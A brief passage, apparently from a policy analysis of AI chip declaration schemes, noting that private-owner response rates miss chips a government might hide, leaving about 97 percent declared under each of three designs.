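The response rates also cover only private owners. If the government were hiding a site with 30,000 of the country's chips, only 97 percent of the country's chips would be declared under any of the three designs, even if every private owner declared in full.
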